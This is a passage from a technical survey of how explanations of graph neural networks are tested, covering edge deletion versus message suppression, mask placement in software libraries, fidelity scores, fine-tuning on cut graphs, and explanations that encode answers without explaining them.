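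The running times are a further reason for doubt. GraphMask took an average of 3 to 12 seconds per explanation, longer than GNNExplainer, although a trained gating function needs only a quick pass. This suggests that Nerini and colleagues trained new gates for each explanation. On the star graphs, GraphMask scored 41.2 when trained that way, compared with 99.4 when the gating function was trained in advance. The benchmark is still relevant to people who train new gates for each explanation. PyTorch Geometric, a standard software library, includes the method as `torch_geometric.explain.algorithm.GraphMaskExplainer`, with the original tolerance of 0.03 as its default.

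*Amortised Post-Hoc Explanation with Exact Preservation for Dynamic Graph Anomaly Detectors* (Nekka, Seba and colleagues, 2026) directly compares shared and separate training. Its detector flags unusual links in a changing network of messages between people. One explanation method uses a single mask network for all flagged links, and another searches for a new mask for each link. Both scale messages towards zero instead of using a learned baseline, so the comparison tests shared training, not GraphMask as a whole.

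The shared network took 0.66 milliseconds per explanation, and the separate search took 268 times as long. The shared network's rankings were also more stable under small changes to the input, with a correlation of 0.913 compared with 0.538. The separate search was better at sufficiency. Keeping only its chosen messages lowered the detector's confidence by 56% of the largest possible drop, compared with 74% for the shared network.

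Hindsight bias would produce this last difference, because a search that optimises each case separately should reproduce each output better, just as one black edge reproduces the answer on a star. The sufficiency score does not show which method found the messages that the detector used, and this dataset has no known correct answer to check them against.

One risk of sharing the mask network is that its rankings may partly reflect patterns in its training data rather than the particular network under study. When Nekka and colleagues replaced the detector's weights with random ones, the shared network's new rankings still had a correlation of 0.27 with the old ones. They point out that the mask network keeps its own training, so it still produces structured rankings.

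### Sufficient messages and the messages a network uses

A learned baseline can carry information. If GraphMask replaces all $n$ of a node's incoming messages with the baseline $b$, sum aggregation still gives the node $n \times b$, which reveals how many neighbours it has. If the task depends on the number of neighbours, GraphMask could remove every message without changing the prediction.

The learned baseline can also stand in for one kind of message. Suppose the star task had only black and blue edges and the same query every time. Training could then set the baseline equal to the message on a blue edge. GraphMask could replace every blue message without changing the output, which would wrongly suggest that the network ignores blue edges when it actually counts them. The recall of 100% shows that this did not happen in the real experiment, where queries vary and other colours are present.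 If the correct edges are unknown, one can repeat the masked run with a different baseline, such as the average message. If the output changes much more, the learned baseline may have been supplying information, or the new one may be disrupting the network.

The shared gating function can also keep messages that a particular prediction doesn't need. In the shortest-path example, t receives 8 from a and 6 from b, so the minimum discards the 8. The gate on a→t depends on the states of a and t and on the message, which are the same whether or not b offers a shorter route. The function must therefore keep the message in both cases or drop it in both. If it keeps the message, the explanation correctly shows that the network compares the two routes, but not which route determined this distance.

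GraphMask can keep too few messages when two of them regularly carry the same information. In the question-answering graph, 32.4% of all coreference edges join mentions that also have a same-wording edge, compared with only 2.3% of the coreference edges that GraphMask kept. Schlichtkrull and colleagues infer that the network relies on coreference only in harder cases, where matching the wording fails. However, the training objective penalizes every message kept, so if either edge is enough, GraphMask may drop one even if the network uses both. An experimenter could distinguish these explanations by replacing the two messages between such a pair of mentions separately and then together, as with the two messages to t.

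## Two meanings of removing an edge

Researchers who report that "removing an edge" changed a prediction may mean either of two operations. Structural deletion takes the edge out of the graph and recomputes everything that depends on the edge set, such as degrees and attention weights. Message suppression sets the edge's messages to zero and leaves the graph unchanged. In *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?*, Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni (2026) work out when the two give the same result and measure how much the choice matters when researchers test explanations of a network.

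Suppose a node averages three messages, 3, 6 and 9, and an experimenter takes away the first two:

| Treatment of the messages 3 and 6 | Average | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 6 | 18 |
| Deleted with their edges | 9 | 9 |
| Set to 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Both replaced with the average, 6 | 7 | 21 |

Under deletion only one message remains, so the average rises from 6 to 9/1 = 9. Under suppression the node still averages three numbers, so the average falls to (0 + 0 + 9)/3 = 3. An experimenter using deletion would conclude that the two messages held the value down, while one using suppression would conclude that they held it up. Replacing both messages with the average gives a third answer, and a learned vector like GraphMask's could give a fourth. If the node adds its messages instead of averaging them, deletion and suppression agree.

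*Characterizing the Influence of Graph Elements* (2022) pointed out that deletion in a GCN also changes the weights on the remaining edges. Suppression does not change those weights.

### When the two operations agree

Di Mauro and colleagues split each message into a weight and a content:

$$m_{uv} = c_{uv}\,\psi_{uv}$$

The content $\psi_{uv}$ depends only on the states of the two nodes, while the weight $c_{uv}$ may also depend on which other edges exist. The weight depends on other edges in a GCN and in GATv2, a revised graph attention network, but not in a GIN, where every weight is 1.

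Let $E$ be the set of arcs and $R$ the arcs to remove. Deletion computes the weights from the remaining arcs, $E \setminus R$. Suppression computes them from all of $E$ and then sets the messages on $R$ to zero. Both operations act in every layer. In GATv2, suppression can still change the attention weights in later layers, because those weights depend on node states that the zeroed messages have changed, but the softmax still includes every original arc.

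The two operations give identical outputs if every layer meets two conditions:

- Adding zero messages does not change the aggregate.
- The weights on the surviving messages do not depend on the edge set.

The prediction must also depend only on the final node states. The result then holds for every graph, every choice of arcs and every setting of the network's parameters. The proof compares the two runs layer by layer:

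1. Both runs start with the same node states, because neither operation changes the input features.
2. Suppose the states are still the same after some layer. Each surviving arc then carries the same content in both runs.
3. Under deletion, the next layer aggregates the surviving messages with recomputed weights. By the second condition, these equal the original weights.
4. Under suppression, the layer aggregates the same weighted messages plus some zeros. By the first condition, the zeros make no difference.
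5. The aggregates are therefore equal, and so are the new node states. Repeating steps 2 to 5 up to the last layer gives equal outputs.

The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, because two violations can cancel. If the averaging node from the earlier example also multiplies every message by its current number of neighbours, deleting the first two edges leaves one message with weight 1, which gives 9. Suppressing them gives (0 + 0 + 3 × 9)/3, which is also 9. Di Mauro and colleagues constructed this kind of layer to show that violations can cancel, and none of the networks they trained uses one.

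#### Common architectures

To show that each violation can matter, they built untrained networks with random weights and tried every possible set of removals on a small irregular graph. The last column gives the largest difference in any logit between the two operations. The GraphSAGE architecture can use either a sum or a mean.

| Layer | Zeros leave the aggregate unchanged | Weights ignore the edge set | Largest gap |
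|---|---|---|---|
| GIN | yes | yes | 0 |
| GraphSAGE with a sum | yes | yes | 0 |
| GCN | yes | no | 0.605 |
| GATv2 | yes | no | 0.715 |
| GraphSAGE with a mean | no | yes | 0.410 |

The two GraphSAGE networks share the same weights, graph and removals, so the difference between them comes only from the aggregation. The other gaps come from random weights on one graph, and training could make them larger or smaller, so they can't be used to rank the architectures.

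Maximum aggregation meets the first condition only if messages are never negative. If a node receives −2 and −5, deleting the −2 leaves a maximum of −5, but setting it to zero gives 0. *Differentiable graph-structured models for inverse design of lattice materials* (2023) avoids this mismatch by replacing a masked message with the smallest value on any edge. If that value is −7, the maximum of −7 and −5 is −5, the same result as deletion. The paper never masks a node's connection to itself, so each node keeps at least one real message.

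### The gap comes from the surviving messages

For a network that adds its weighted messages, the difference in the first layer has an exact formula. Under deletion, node $v$ receives the surviving messages with new weights:

$$\sum_{(u,v) \in E \setminus R} c_{uv}(E \setminus R)\,\psi_{uv}$$

Under suppression it receives the same contents with their old weights, plus a zero for each removed arc:

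$$\sum_{(u,v) \in E \setminus R} c_{uv}(E)\,\psi_{uv} \;+\; 0$$

Subtracting the second from the first gives

$$\Delta_v = \sum_{(u,v) \in E \setminus R} \big[c_{uv}(E \setminus R) - c_{uv}(E)\big]\,\psi_{uv}$$

No removed arc appears in this sum. The two operations treat the removed messages identically in the first layer, and the whole difference between them comes from messages that the experimenter did not mean to change.

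The formula also covers the averaging node, since an average of $n$ messages is a sum with weights of $1/n$. Deletion raises the weight on the 9 from 1/3 to 1, so the gap is (1 − 1/3) × 9 = 6, the difference between 9 and 3. Losing the first two messages lowers the value by 3, and giving the last one more weight raises it by 6, so deletion raises the value by 3 overall.

A GCN works similarly, but it also weights the node's own state, because each node counts as its own neighbour. Take a centre node with three leaves. The centre then has degree 4 and each leaf has degree 2, so a leaf's message to the centre has weight 1/√(4 × 2) = 0.354 and the centre's own state has weight 1/4. Deleting two of the edges raises both weights to 1/2, while suppressing their messages leaves the weights unchanged. If the remaining leaf sends 9 and the centre's own state is 4, the centre receives 0.5 × 9 + 0.5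 × 4 = 6.5 under deletion and 0.354 × 9 + 0.25 × 4 = 4.18 under suppression. The centre's own state accounts for 1 of the 2.32 difference, even though it isn't sent along an edge between two nodes.

A bigger change in the weights does not guarantee a bigger gap. If two surviving messages are 1 and −1 and both their weights rise by 2, the changes cancel and the gap is 0. If the only surviving message is 1 and its weight rises by 1, the gap is 1. From the second layer on, the node states may also differ between the two runs. The message contents then differ as well as the weights, and this formula no longer applies.

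### Where software places an edge mask

For explanation methods that learn a mask for each edge, what a mask of 0 means depends on where the code applies it.

GNNExplainer originally applied its mask to the graph. Ying, Bourgeois and colleagues (2019), in *GNNExplainer*, look for a small subgraph that preserves as much information as possible about the network's prediction. The method gives every edge an adjustable number, converts it to a value between 0 and 1 with a sigmoid function $\sigma$, and multiplies the adjacency matrix $A$ by the result. It then adjusts these numbers, $M$, to minimise

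$$-\log P\big(\hat y \mid A \odot \sigma(M)\big) + \text{penalties}$$

Here $\hat y$ is the class to explain, and $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The penalties favour small masks and mask values close to 0 or 1. At the end, a threshold removes the edges with low values. If the network computes its degrees from the masked matrix, a mask value of 0 is equivalent to structural deletion.

The version in PyTorch Geometric instead multiplies each message by its mask after the layer has computed the message and before it aggregates (*Source code for torch_geometric.nn.conv.message_passing*). By then a GCN's message already includes its degree weight, so a mask of 0 means suppression. If a layer adds self-loops, the code gives them a fixed mask of 1. Fey, Sunil and colleagues (2025), in *PyG 2.0*, explain that the library applies the mask in every layer and uses the same mechanism to run methods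 from Captum, a general explanation library that includes integrated gradients.

The placement matters for partial masks too. Suppose each of the averaging node's three messages has a mask of 0.5. If the mask is applied before the average, the node divides by the total mask, and the result stays at (1.5 + 3 + 4.5)/1.5 = 6. If the mask multiplies the messages afterwards, the node still divides by three, and the result falls to 9/3 = 3. In the first case only the relative sizes of the masks matter, so the size penalty can shrink them all together without changing this node's average.

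#### The test may use a mask as well

A common check removes an explanation's edges and counts how often the predicted class changes. PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.metric.fidelity* does this by passing 1 minus the explanation's mask to the network. The prediction function, in PyTorch Geometric's *Source code for torch_geometric.explain.explainer*, keeps the full list of edges, so the library suppresses messages both to build an explanation and to test it. Unless the user sets a threshold, the test does not suppress the messages completely, since an edge with a mask value of 0.7 keeps 30% of its message.

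Someone who takes the same explanation, deletes its top edges from the edge list and runs the network again is using a different test.

In another library, DGL, the user's own model applies the mask. According to the documentation, the model should multiply the messages by the mask. One of the documentation's examples does so before taking a mean, so masked messages still count in the denominator, as in the suppression row of the first table.

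#### Cases that blur the distinction

*COMBINEX* (2025), which looks for changes to a graph that alter a prediction, includes a theorem that setting an edge's weight to zero is equivalent to removing the edge. Its layer divides each node's incoming sum by the node's degree, but the proof covers only the sum, showing that the removed neighbour drops out of it. The theorem holds if the code computes degrees from the edge weights. If the degree still counts the zero-weight edge, the results of the two operations can differ as much as the values 3 and 9 in the first table.

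Bhattacharya and Manwani (2026), in *EdgeMask-DG*, use a mask that fits neither definition. They train an attention network to stay accurate under masks chosen to worsen its predictions. The mask multiplies the message and enters the attention score. They write that a mask of 0 removes the edge from both the message and the score, but the score also depends on the two nodes' states, so the masked edge is still included in the softmax.

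Suppose two neighbours have exponentiated scores of 3 and 1, so the softmax gives them weights of 0.75 and 0.25. Deleting the first edge raises the second neighbour's weight to 1, while suppressing the first message leaves it at 0.25. If a mask lowers the first exponentiated score from 3 to 1, the second neighbour's weight becomes 0.5. The network learns how the mask affects the score, so a mask of 0 could also raise the first score and push the second neighbour's weight below 0.25.

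Nekka and colleagues chose suppression deliberately for their anomaly detector. They compute degrees on the unmasked graph and say that this makes the explained detector match the original exactly when every mask is 1. But degrees computed from the masks would also equal the original ones in that case. The choice matters only when some masks are below 1. A node that keeps one message in five still divides by its full degree, so the input from its neighbours may shrink sharply even if the explanation has kept the right message.

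### Building a ranking one way and testing it the other

To measure the practical effect, Di Mauro and colleagues ranked edges using each operation and tested both rankings under each operation. They trained GIN, GCN and GATv2 graph classifiers on four synthetic and five real datasets. For each combination of dataset and architecture, they trained 40 networks, with ten random seeds at each depth from 2 to 5 layers. They explained up to 50 test graphs per network.

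They built the rankings with integrated gradients, raising a gate on every arc from 0 to 1. In the structural ranking, the gates act before the network computes degree weights or attention, and in the message ranking they act afterwards. Each ranking's scores add up to the change in output when all the gates go from closed to open. They used enough steps to keep the error in this total below 5%, but the individual scores or their order can still be wrong even when the total is correct.

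The test removes the top 10%, 20% and so on up to 50% of arcs and records how far the logit of the originally predicted class falls. The area under this curve is the ranking's score. Write $F_{SM}$ for the score of a structural ranking tested by message suppression, and likewise for the other three pairs. Two comparisons show whether each ranking does better under its own test:

$$C_S = F_{SS} - F_{MS}, \qquad C_M = F_{MM} - F_{SM}$$

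Their sum, $D = C_S + C_M$, is the interaction. If $D$ is not zero, the difference between the two rankings depends on the test. $D$ can be positive even when only one ranking does better than the other on its own test. For example, $C_S = 2$ and $C_M = -1$ give $D = 1$.

GIN serves as a control because deletion and suppression must agree there. They agreed on all nine datasets, and the largest difference in logit scores was 0.0000093, which is consistent with rounding. The researchers compared the two tests directly because $D$ could also be zero if two errors cancelled.

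Eleven other combinations were usable, eight with GCN and three with GATv2. The classifiers for Tox21, a toxicity dataset, gave nearly the same answer for every molecule, so the analysis left them out. The table gives $C_S$ and $C_M$ for integrated gradients, followed by the same quantities for GNNExplainer:

| Dataset and network | Integrated gradients, $C_S$ | Integrated gradients, $C_M$ | GNNExplainer, $C_S$ | GNNExplainer, $C_M$ |
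|---|---|---|---|---|
| BA-2Motifs, GCN | −0.548 | 0.285 | 1.380 | −0.319 |
| BA-MultiShapes, GCN | 1.491 | 1.632 | −0.141 | −0.705 |
| SPMotif, GCN | 0.090 | 0.407 | 0.083 | −0.259 |
| Synth-Dist, GCN | −0.112 | 1.243 | −0.021 | 0.063 |
| MUTAG, GCN | 0.438 | 0.300 | 0.046 | 0.039 |
| Mutagenicity, GCN | 0.892 | 0.222 | 0.380 | 0.031 |
| BACE, GCN | 0.484 | 0.353 | 0.230 | −0.021 |
| Reddit-Binary, GCN | 0.572 | 0.681 | 0.093 | −0.045 |
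| MUTAG, GATv2 | 0.132 | 0.165 | 0.037 | 0.000 |
| Mutagenicity, GATv2 | 0.168 | 0.107 | 0.105 | 0.030 |
| BACE, GATv2 | 0.333 | 0.200 | 0.189 | 0.036 |

With integrated gradients, the interaction was positive in 10 of the 11 combinations, and for all ten seeds in each of those 10. In nine combinations, each ranking performed best under its own test.

The direction of this result is unsurprising, because each ranking comes from scores that add up to the effect of its own kind of removal. The experiment shows that the advantage is consistent enough to decide which ranking looks better. The size of the advantage is harder to judge, because the tables give differences between scores but not the scores themselves. The evidence for attention networks is also limited, because all three GATv2 combinations use molecules and the study therefore cannot separate the effect of the architecture from that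 of the data.

#### The two exceptions

The task in BA-2Motifs is to tell whether a random graph has a five-node "house" or a five-node ring attached. The message ranking did better in both tests, and the interaction averaged −0.263 across depths, with a 95% interval from −0.561 to 0.064. The interaction varied widely with depth. It was 0.43 with two layers, −0.18 with three, −0.92 with four and −0.38 with five.

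In Synth-Dist, every graph contains two identical houses, and the network must decide whether the distance between them is below a threshold. The interaction was clearly positive, at 1.131, but the message ranking again did better on both tests, by 1.243 under suppression and by only 0.112 under deletion. Averaging over depths may obscure the result here too. The GIN networks' accuracy rose from 62% with two layers to 100% with five, and if the GCNs behaved similarly, the average mixes networks that had learned the task with others that had not.

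### The output measure and the unit of removal

The main results use the logit of the predicted class. The researchers also measured the margin, which compares that logit with those of the other classes, and the probability of the predicted class. The same intervention can affect these measures differently. If there are two classes and an intervention changes their logits from 4 and 1 to 2 and −1, the first logit falls by 2, but the margin stays at 3 and the probability does not change.

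The interaction was positive in nine combinations on the margin and ten on the probability. Each ranking did best on its own test in eight and nine, respectively. The totals barely changed, but different combinations contributed to them. SPMotif no longer had a clear interaction on either measure, while BA-2Motifs gained one on the probability.

The result of a side comparison between GNNExplainer and SubgraphX, which searches for connected subgraphs, also depended on the measure. On the GCN for Mutagenicity, deleting GNNExplainer's edges changed the predicted class 7.24 percentage points more often than deleting the same number of arcs chosen by SubgraphX. The drop in the logit did not differ clearly between the two methods.

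Di Mauro and colleagues chose the logit as the main measure, and added datasets, after discarding an earlier run that had used only the positive part of the scores. The choice of measure was therefore not fully independent of the data. They made both decisions before looking at the new results, but say that the study does not count as a clean preregistration. They also raised the tolerance for the GIN control on the margin to 0.00002 after seeing one of the gaps. This change matters little, because the largest gap was 0.000018.

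#### One arc or both

The experiments above rank and remove each arc separately. Removing the arc from $u$ to $v$ leaves $v$'s messages to $u$ in place, so the network may run on a graph with many one-way connections even though every original edge went both ways.

The researchers repeated the integrated-gradients analysis, treating the two arcs of each edge as one unit and summing their scores. All 11 combinations then had a positive interaction, and in all of them each ranking did best on its own test. The interaction for BA-2Motifs rose from −0.263 to 0.332, with a 95% interval from 0.177 to 0.488. The main exception therefore depends on removing arcs one at a time.

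Removing both arcs makes sense when the question is about a chemical bond or a road, which exists in both directions. Removing one arc is better for tracing where information flows. In the shortest-path example, the message from b to t set the distance at t, while the message from t to b had no effect. A combined score would hide this difference, and scores of 0.4 and −0.4 for the two arcs would add up to zero.

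### Weaker results with GNNExplainer

Di Mauro and colleagues also trained GNNExplainer with both kinds of mask, one applied before the degree or attention weights are computed and the other after, as in PyTorch Geometric. Each mask's ranking did better than the other's on the matching removal test in only 4 of the 11 combinations.

The last two columns of the table show that neither mask always won its own test. The structural mask usually won when the researchers deleted edges, but in four combinations (BA-2Motifs, SPMotif, and the GCNs for BACE and Reddit-Binary) it also won when they suppressed messages. In BA-MultiShapes, each mask did better on the other's test. One possible reason is that GNNExplainer looks for sufficient edges, whereas the test measures necessity, so even a well-trained mask might not win its own test.

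The rankings were also unstable. Restarting GNNExplainer on the same graph often gave a ranking only weakly correlated with the previous one, and in a separate pilot the rankings showed no sign of settling after up to 1,600 training steps. The main comparison used 100 steps and five restarts, so it applies to those particular rankings and provides little evidence of what a fully trained mask would do.

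A simpler check avoids part of this problem by taking each ranking from the PyTorch Geometric version and testing it by both deletion and suppression. Since the ranking stays the same, any difference comes from the test. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in seven combinations on the logit, eight on the margin and nine on the probability. On the logit, suppression gave the higher score in five of the seven and deletion in the other two. For BA-2Motifs, suppression gave the higher score on the logit and deletion on the probability, with the same rankings and networks.

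Two papers could therefore report different "fidelity" scores for the same explainer without either being wrong. Even a high score means only that the output changed a lot under that particular intervention, not that the explanation is right.

### Which operation fits which question

Di Mauro and colleagues do not claim that either operation is the correct one. Deleting an edge shows what the network would predict if the input graph did not have that edge. This is the relevant prediction for someone planning a road closure, who wants the network to treat the junction as having one road fewer.

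Suppression is closer to a test of mechanism. It measures how much the prediction depends on what an edge carries when the rest of the graph stays the same, similar to tests that hold part of a calculation fixed to isolate one route. The result still depends on using zero as the replacement, because a mean includes the zero and is pulled toward it.

Some edges matter under only one of the two meanings. Suppressing an edge whose message is already zero has no effect, but deleting it from a GCN still changes the weights on neighbouring edges. Schlichtkrull and colleagues called such edges "superfluous for all purposes other than normalization".

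If the question does not determine which test to use, Di Mauro and colleagues recommend running both and reporting the operation, output measure, target class and unit of removal for each. When the results differ, the difference measures how much of an edge's apparent importance comes from the extra weight on the remaining edges. Both tests can also put the network in states it did not encounter in training. Deleting a bond can produce a chemically impossible molecule, and suppressing messages can leave a node with three neighbours and almost no input.

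## When an intervention takes the network outside its training data

An experimenter deletes the three bonds that an explanation method ranks highest, and the network's classification of the molecule changes from toxic to safe. The network may have relied on those bonds. But its training data may also have contained no fragmented molecules, in which case its output for the cut graph is poor evidence of how it classifies intact ones. This off-distribution objection applies whether the experimenter deletes edges or suppresses their messages.

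Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023) illustrate this problem in *GInX-Eval* with MUTAG, a dataset of molecules labelled by whether they cause mutations. They gave a trained GIN only the fragments that explain why certain molecules are toxic, and recorded the vector that the readout produced for each fragment. In two-dimensional projections, these vectors lay closer to those of non-toxic molecules than to those of toxic ones. The network classified the fragments as non-toxic, although chemically they are valid toxic fragments.

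Projections can distort distances, and the result could also mean that this network needs the rest of the molecule to recognise toxicity. The output alone is not enough to tell which interpretation is right. Amara and colleagues found the same ambiguity when they ranked explanation methods by a common sufficiency score. A ranking that put the irrelevant edges first scored best on a dataset made from images of digits, and random edges scored best on BA-2Motifs.

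### Retraining on the cut graphs

One remedy is to make the cut graphs familiar. Hooker and colleagues did this for image classifiers in 2018, by retraining them on images without the supposedly important features. GInX-Eval adapts the idea to graphs, but fine-tunes the existing network instead of training a new one:

1. An explanation method scores the edges of every training and test graph.
2. The experimenter deletes the highest-scoring fraction $t$ of edges from each graph.
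3. The network trains further on the cut training graphs.
4. The experimenter measures its accuracy on the cut test graphs, then repeats the procedure for other values of $t$, from 0.1 to 0.9.

The score is the resulting error rate:

$$\text{GInX}(t) = 1 - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f_t(G_i \setminus R_i(t)) = y_i\big]$$

Here $f_t$ is the network fine-tuned at level $t$, $R_i(t)$ is the set of edges deleted from test graph $G_i$, and $y_i$ is the correct label. A high score means the network could not make up for the deleted edges with the rest of the graph.

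Amara and colleagues checked the procedure on random graphs with either a house or a grid attached, where the edges that determine the label are known. Without fine-tuning, accuracy fell even when they deleted the irrelevant edges first. Fine-tuning removed that fall, but deleting the relevant edges first still caused a sharp drop. This is good evidence for the objection, because the fall that fine-tuning removed cannot have come from losing information about the label.

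The size of the correction is less clear because the paper's appendix gives conflicting figures. On MUTAG, deleting 90% of the edges, relevant ones first, lowered accuracy by 0.25 without fine-tuning. With fine-tuning, the drop was 0.18 according to one passage and 28% according to another.

Amara and colleagues conclude that several popular methods, including integrated gradients, do no better than choosing edges at random. But on every dataset with known answers except Benzene, deleting random edges lowered accuracy about as much as deleting the known relevant ones. They attribute this to correlations between edges. Whatever the cause, a score that barely separates relevant edges from random ones is a weak basis for dismissing these methods.

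Fine-tuning also changes the network under study. Suppose every toxic molecule in a dataset contains two chemical groups, A and B, and the original network uses only A. After the experimenter deletes A, fine-tuning can teach the network to use B. Accuracy recovers, and A appears unimportant even though the original network depended on it entirely. GInX-Eval therefore measures what the deleted edges add to the information in the remaining graph, which depends partly on the data.

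The cuts can also leak the label. If an explanation method always picks edges near the centre of toxic molecules and near the rim of the others, the network can learn to recognise toxicity from where the gaps are. The procedure also requires nine rounds of fine-tuning for each explanation method, one for each value of $t$. Amara and colleagues recommend it for checking other measures, not for routine use.

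### Removing a random part of the explanation

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks*, leave the network unchanged and remove fewer edges. They point out that the usual explanation for MUTAG, a nitro group, has only two edges, so the two standard tests, deleting the explanation and deleting everything else, both produce odd graphs.

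Let $R$ be the explanation, $p(G)$ the probability that the network assigns to the label of graph $G$, and $E_\alpha(S)$ a random sample that includes each edge of $S$ with probability $\alpha$. The robust scores are

$$\text{Fid}_{+} = \mathbb{E}\big[p(G) - p\big(G \setminus E_{\alpha_1}(R)\big)\big]$$

$$\text{Fid}_{-} = \mathbb{E}\big[p(G) - p\big(R \cup E_{\alpha_2}(G \setminus R)\big)\big]$$

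A high $\text{Fid}_{+}$ indicates that the explanation is necessary, and a low $\text{Fid}_{-}$ indicates that it is sufficient. Setting $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0$ gives the usual scores. Zheng and colleagues set $\alpha_1 = 0.1$ and $\alpha_2 = 0.9$ and averaged over 50 samples. Each sample therefore removes about a tenth of the explanation's edges for $\text{Fid}_{+}$ and about a tenth of the edges outside it for $\text{Fid}_{-}$.

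To compare the scores, they started from graphs with a known motif that determines the label, and spoiled the correct explanation by dropping some of its edges and adding irrelevant ones. $\text{Fid}_{+}$ should fall as the explanation gets further from the motif, which would give a rank correlation of −1:

| Dataset | GCN, usual | GCN, robust | GIN, usual | GIN, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | 0.229 | −0.990 | 0.200 | −1.000 |
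| Tree-Grid | 0.095 | −1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| BA-2Motifs | −0.924 | −1.000 | −0.838 | −1.000 |
| MUTAG | −0.190 | −1.000 | −1.000 | −1.000 |

The robust score orders the explanations almost perfectly in seven of the eight cases. In the eighth, GIN on Tree-Grid, both scores order them exactly backwards, and Zheng and colleagues suspect that GIN generalises poorly on this node-level task. The comparison assumes that each network uses the motif. If a network had learned some other cue, the score that agreed best with the motif would be the wrong one to trust.

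Removing fewer edges keeps the graph closer to the training data but makes the test less informative. If $\alpha_1$, the probability of removing each explanation edge, is 0, the graph never changes and every explanation scores zero. At 0.1, a sample leaves a two-edge explanation intact with probability 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

Redundancy also becomes harder to detect. In the two-step shortest-path example, t can be reached through a or through b. If the output is only whether t has been reached, deleting both a–t and b–t always changes it, so the usual $\text{Fid}_{+}$ is 1. The robust version deletes each edge independently with probability 0.1. It therefore deletes both with probability 0.01, which is also its expected value, and there is a 60% chance that none of 50 samples deletes both.

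Members of the same group later proposed *F-Fidelity* (2025), which *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* lists among the responses to this objection. It fine-tunes the network on inputs with random parts masked. Because the masks do not depend on any explanation, one fine-tuned network can be used to compare several explanation methods, and the network cannot learn the label from the positions of the masked parts. But the tested network still differs from the original, and fine-tuning on random masks may not prepare it for the removal of a whole motif.

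### Why different tests rank explanations differently

All these scores average the change in output over a set of modified graphs that the experimenter chooses. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025) show in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs* that this choice can move a score from one end of its range to the other.

Their construction for sufficiency starts with an explanation that scores perfectly because none of the modified graphs in the set changes the output. The same explanation scores as badly as possible on a different set, containing only a graph that includes the explanation but gets a very different output. This requires only that such a graph exists, and one often does. Existing tests differ in much the same way, since zeroing features, deleting all the edges outside the explanation and deleting only a few of them produce sets of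 graphs with little or no overlap.

The experimental evidence is weaker than the proof. Azzolin and colleagues compared three networks that select a subgraph and classify the graph from it. When the modifications included swapping in parts of other graphs, LECI scored 81 for sufficiency and GSAT 78. When the modifications only removed random edges, LECI scored 82 and GSAT 84. The order changed, but the gaps are no larger than the variation between training runs. The third network, CIGA, went from last place with 65 to first with 85 on test graphs unlike the training data, but in that comparison the graphs to be explained changed along with the modifications.

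They also found that necessity scores, including the robust $\text{Fid}_{+}$, can fail to penalize useless edges in an explanation. In a one-layer GNN on a line of nodes, where each node sends messages to the next, only the last edge can affect the last node. An explanation containing just that edge gets the same score as one containing the whole line, because deleting either explanation removes the one relevant edge. Random deletion does not help, because it removes that edge with the same probability however many useless edges the explanation contains.

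The proposed fix is to delete a fixed number of edges. Deleting one edge always removes the relevant edge from a one-edge explanation, but does so only one time in ten from a ten-edge explanation. For GSAT, enlarging the explanation from the top 30% of edges to the top 90% raised the robust score from 18 to 21 and lowered the new score from 54 to 34.

Perfect scores would not solve the problem either. Some GNNs are injective, meaning that any difference in the part of the graph they take as input changes the output. Azzolin and colleagues prove that, for a node prediction by such a network with $L$ layers, the only explanation that is both strictly necessary and strictly sufficient is everything within $L$ steps of the node. For a graph-level prediction, it is the entire graph. These explanations don't depend on the network's learned weights, so they reveal nothing about its training.

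### Accurate networks with irrelevant explanations

A network that selects its own explanation seems to avoid these difficulties, because its classifier receives only the selected part. Azzolin, Teso and colleagues (2026), in *GNN Explanations that Do Not Explain and How to Find Them*, construct a case where this fails. Each graph contains red and blue nodes, plus one green and one violet node with no edges. The task is to tell whether there are more blue nodes than red. A network can solve it as follows:

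- The selector counts the red and blue nodes. It returns the violet node if blue is ahead and the green node otherwise.
- The classifier answers "yes" for violet and "no" for green.

The accuracy is perfect, yet the explanation is always a node that occurs in every graph and is irrelevant to the task. The selector determines the answer itself and encodes it in the choice of node. This is more extreme than hindsight bias, where the one black edge that a search keeps is at least part of the evidence.

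Azzolin and colleagues prove that five published designs, GSAT among them, can reach the lowest possible error in this way. They then trained networks to do it deliberately, by adding a penalty whenever the selector chose anything other than the designated nodes. These were background pixels for digits and punctuation for sentences. Next they counted how many of the resulting explanations each test rejected, meaning that some permitted modification changed the predicted class. The figures for GSAT are percentages:

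| Dataset | Accuracy, normal training | Accuracy, manipulated | Rejected by usual $\text{Fid}_{-}$ | Rejected by robust $\text{Fid}_{-}$ | Rejected by EST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red and blue nodes | 100.0 | 99.1 | 12 | 11 | 49 |
| Digits | 94.7 | 93.8 | 65 | 99 | 100 |
| MUTAG | 80.6 | 79.6 | 21 | 70 | 94 |
| Sentences | 84.0 | 82.6 | 51 | 14 | 62 |

The robust score fails on the coloured nodes because it deletes only edges, while the answer depends on how many nodes there are of each colour. The usual score fails when the explanation is the green node and the test deletes everything else. Red and blue then tie at zero, so the selector returns green again and the answer does not change.

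The last column is a new test, the Extension Sufficiency Test (EST), which looks for the largest change over all graphs between the explanation and the full input:

$$\text{EST}(R, G) = \max_{R \subseteq G' \subseteq G} d\big(f(G), f(G')\big)$$

The function $d$ measures the difference between two predictions. Suppose a graph has three red and five blue nodes, so the explanation is the violet node. Removing three blue nodes puts red ahead and changes the answer from yes to no. The violet node was present throughout, so it was not sufficient for a yes. There are too many such graphs to check them all, and the table reflects 50 attempts per explanation. With more attempts, the rejection rate reached about 65%.

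The original objection applies again to EST, because it keeps the worst result from many cut graphs, and that result may come from the graph least like the training data. Azzolin and colleagues accept that EST will sometimes reject a sound explanation, because they consider it worse to approve a misleading one.

Networks can also learn such codes without manipulation. SMGNN, trained in the normal way to give small explanations, was 98.9% accurate on the coloured nodes while highlighting green and violet ones, and EST rejected 87% of its explanations. On digits, SMGNN highlighted the background, whereas GSAT selected the digit itself and EST rejected only 2.4% of its explanations. On sentences, GSAT returned the whole graph and EST rejected nothing, which is correct, but such explanations don't help the reader.

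### Internal states that the network never produces

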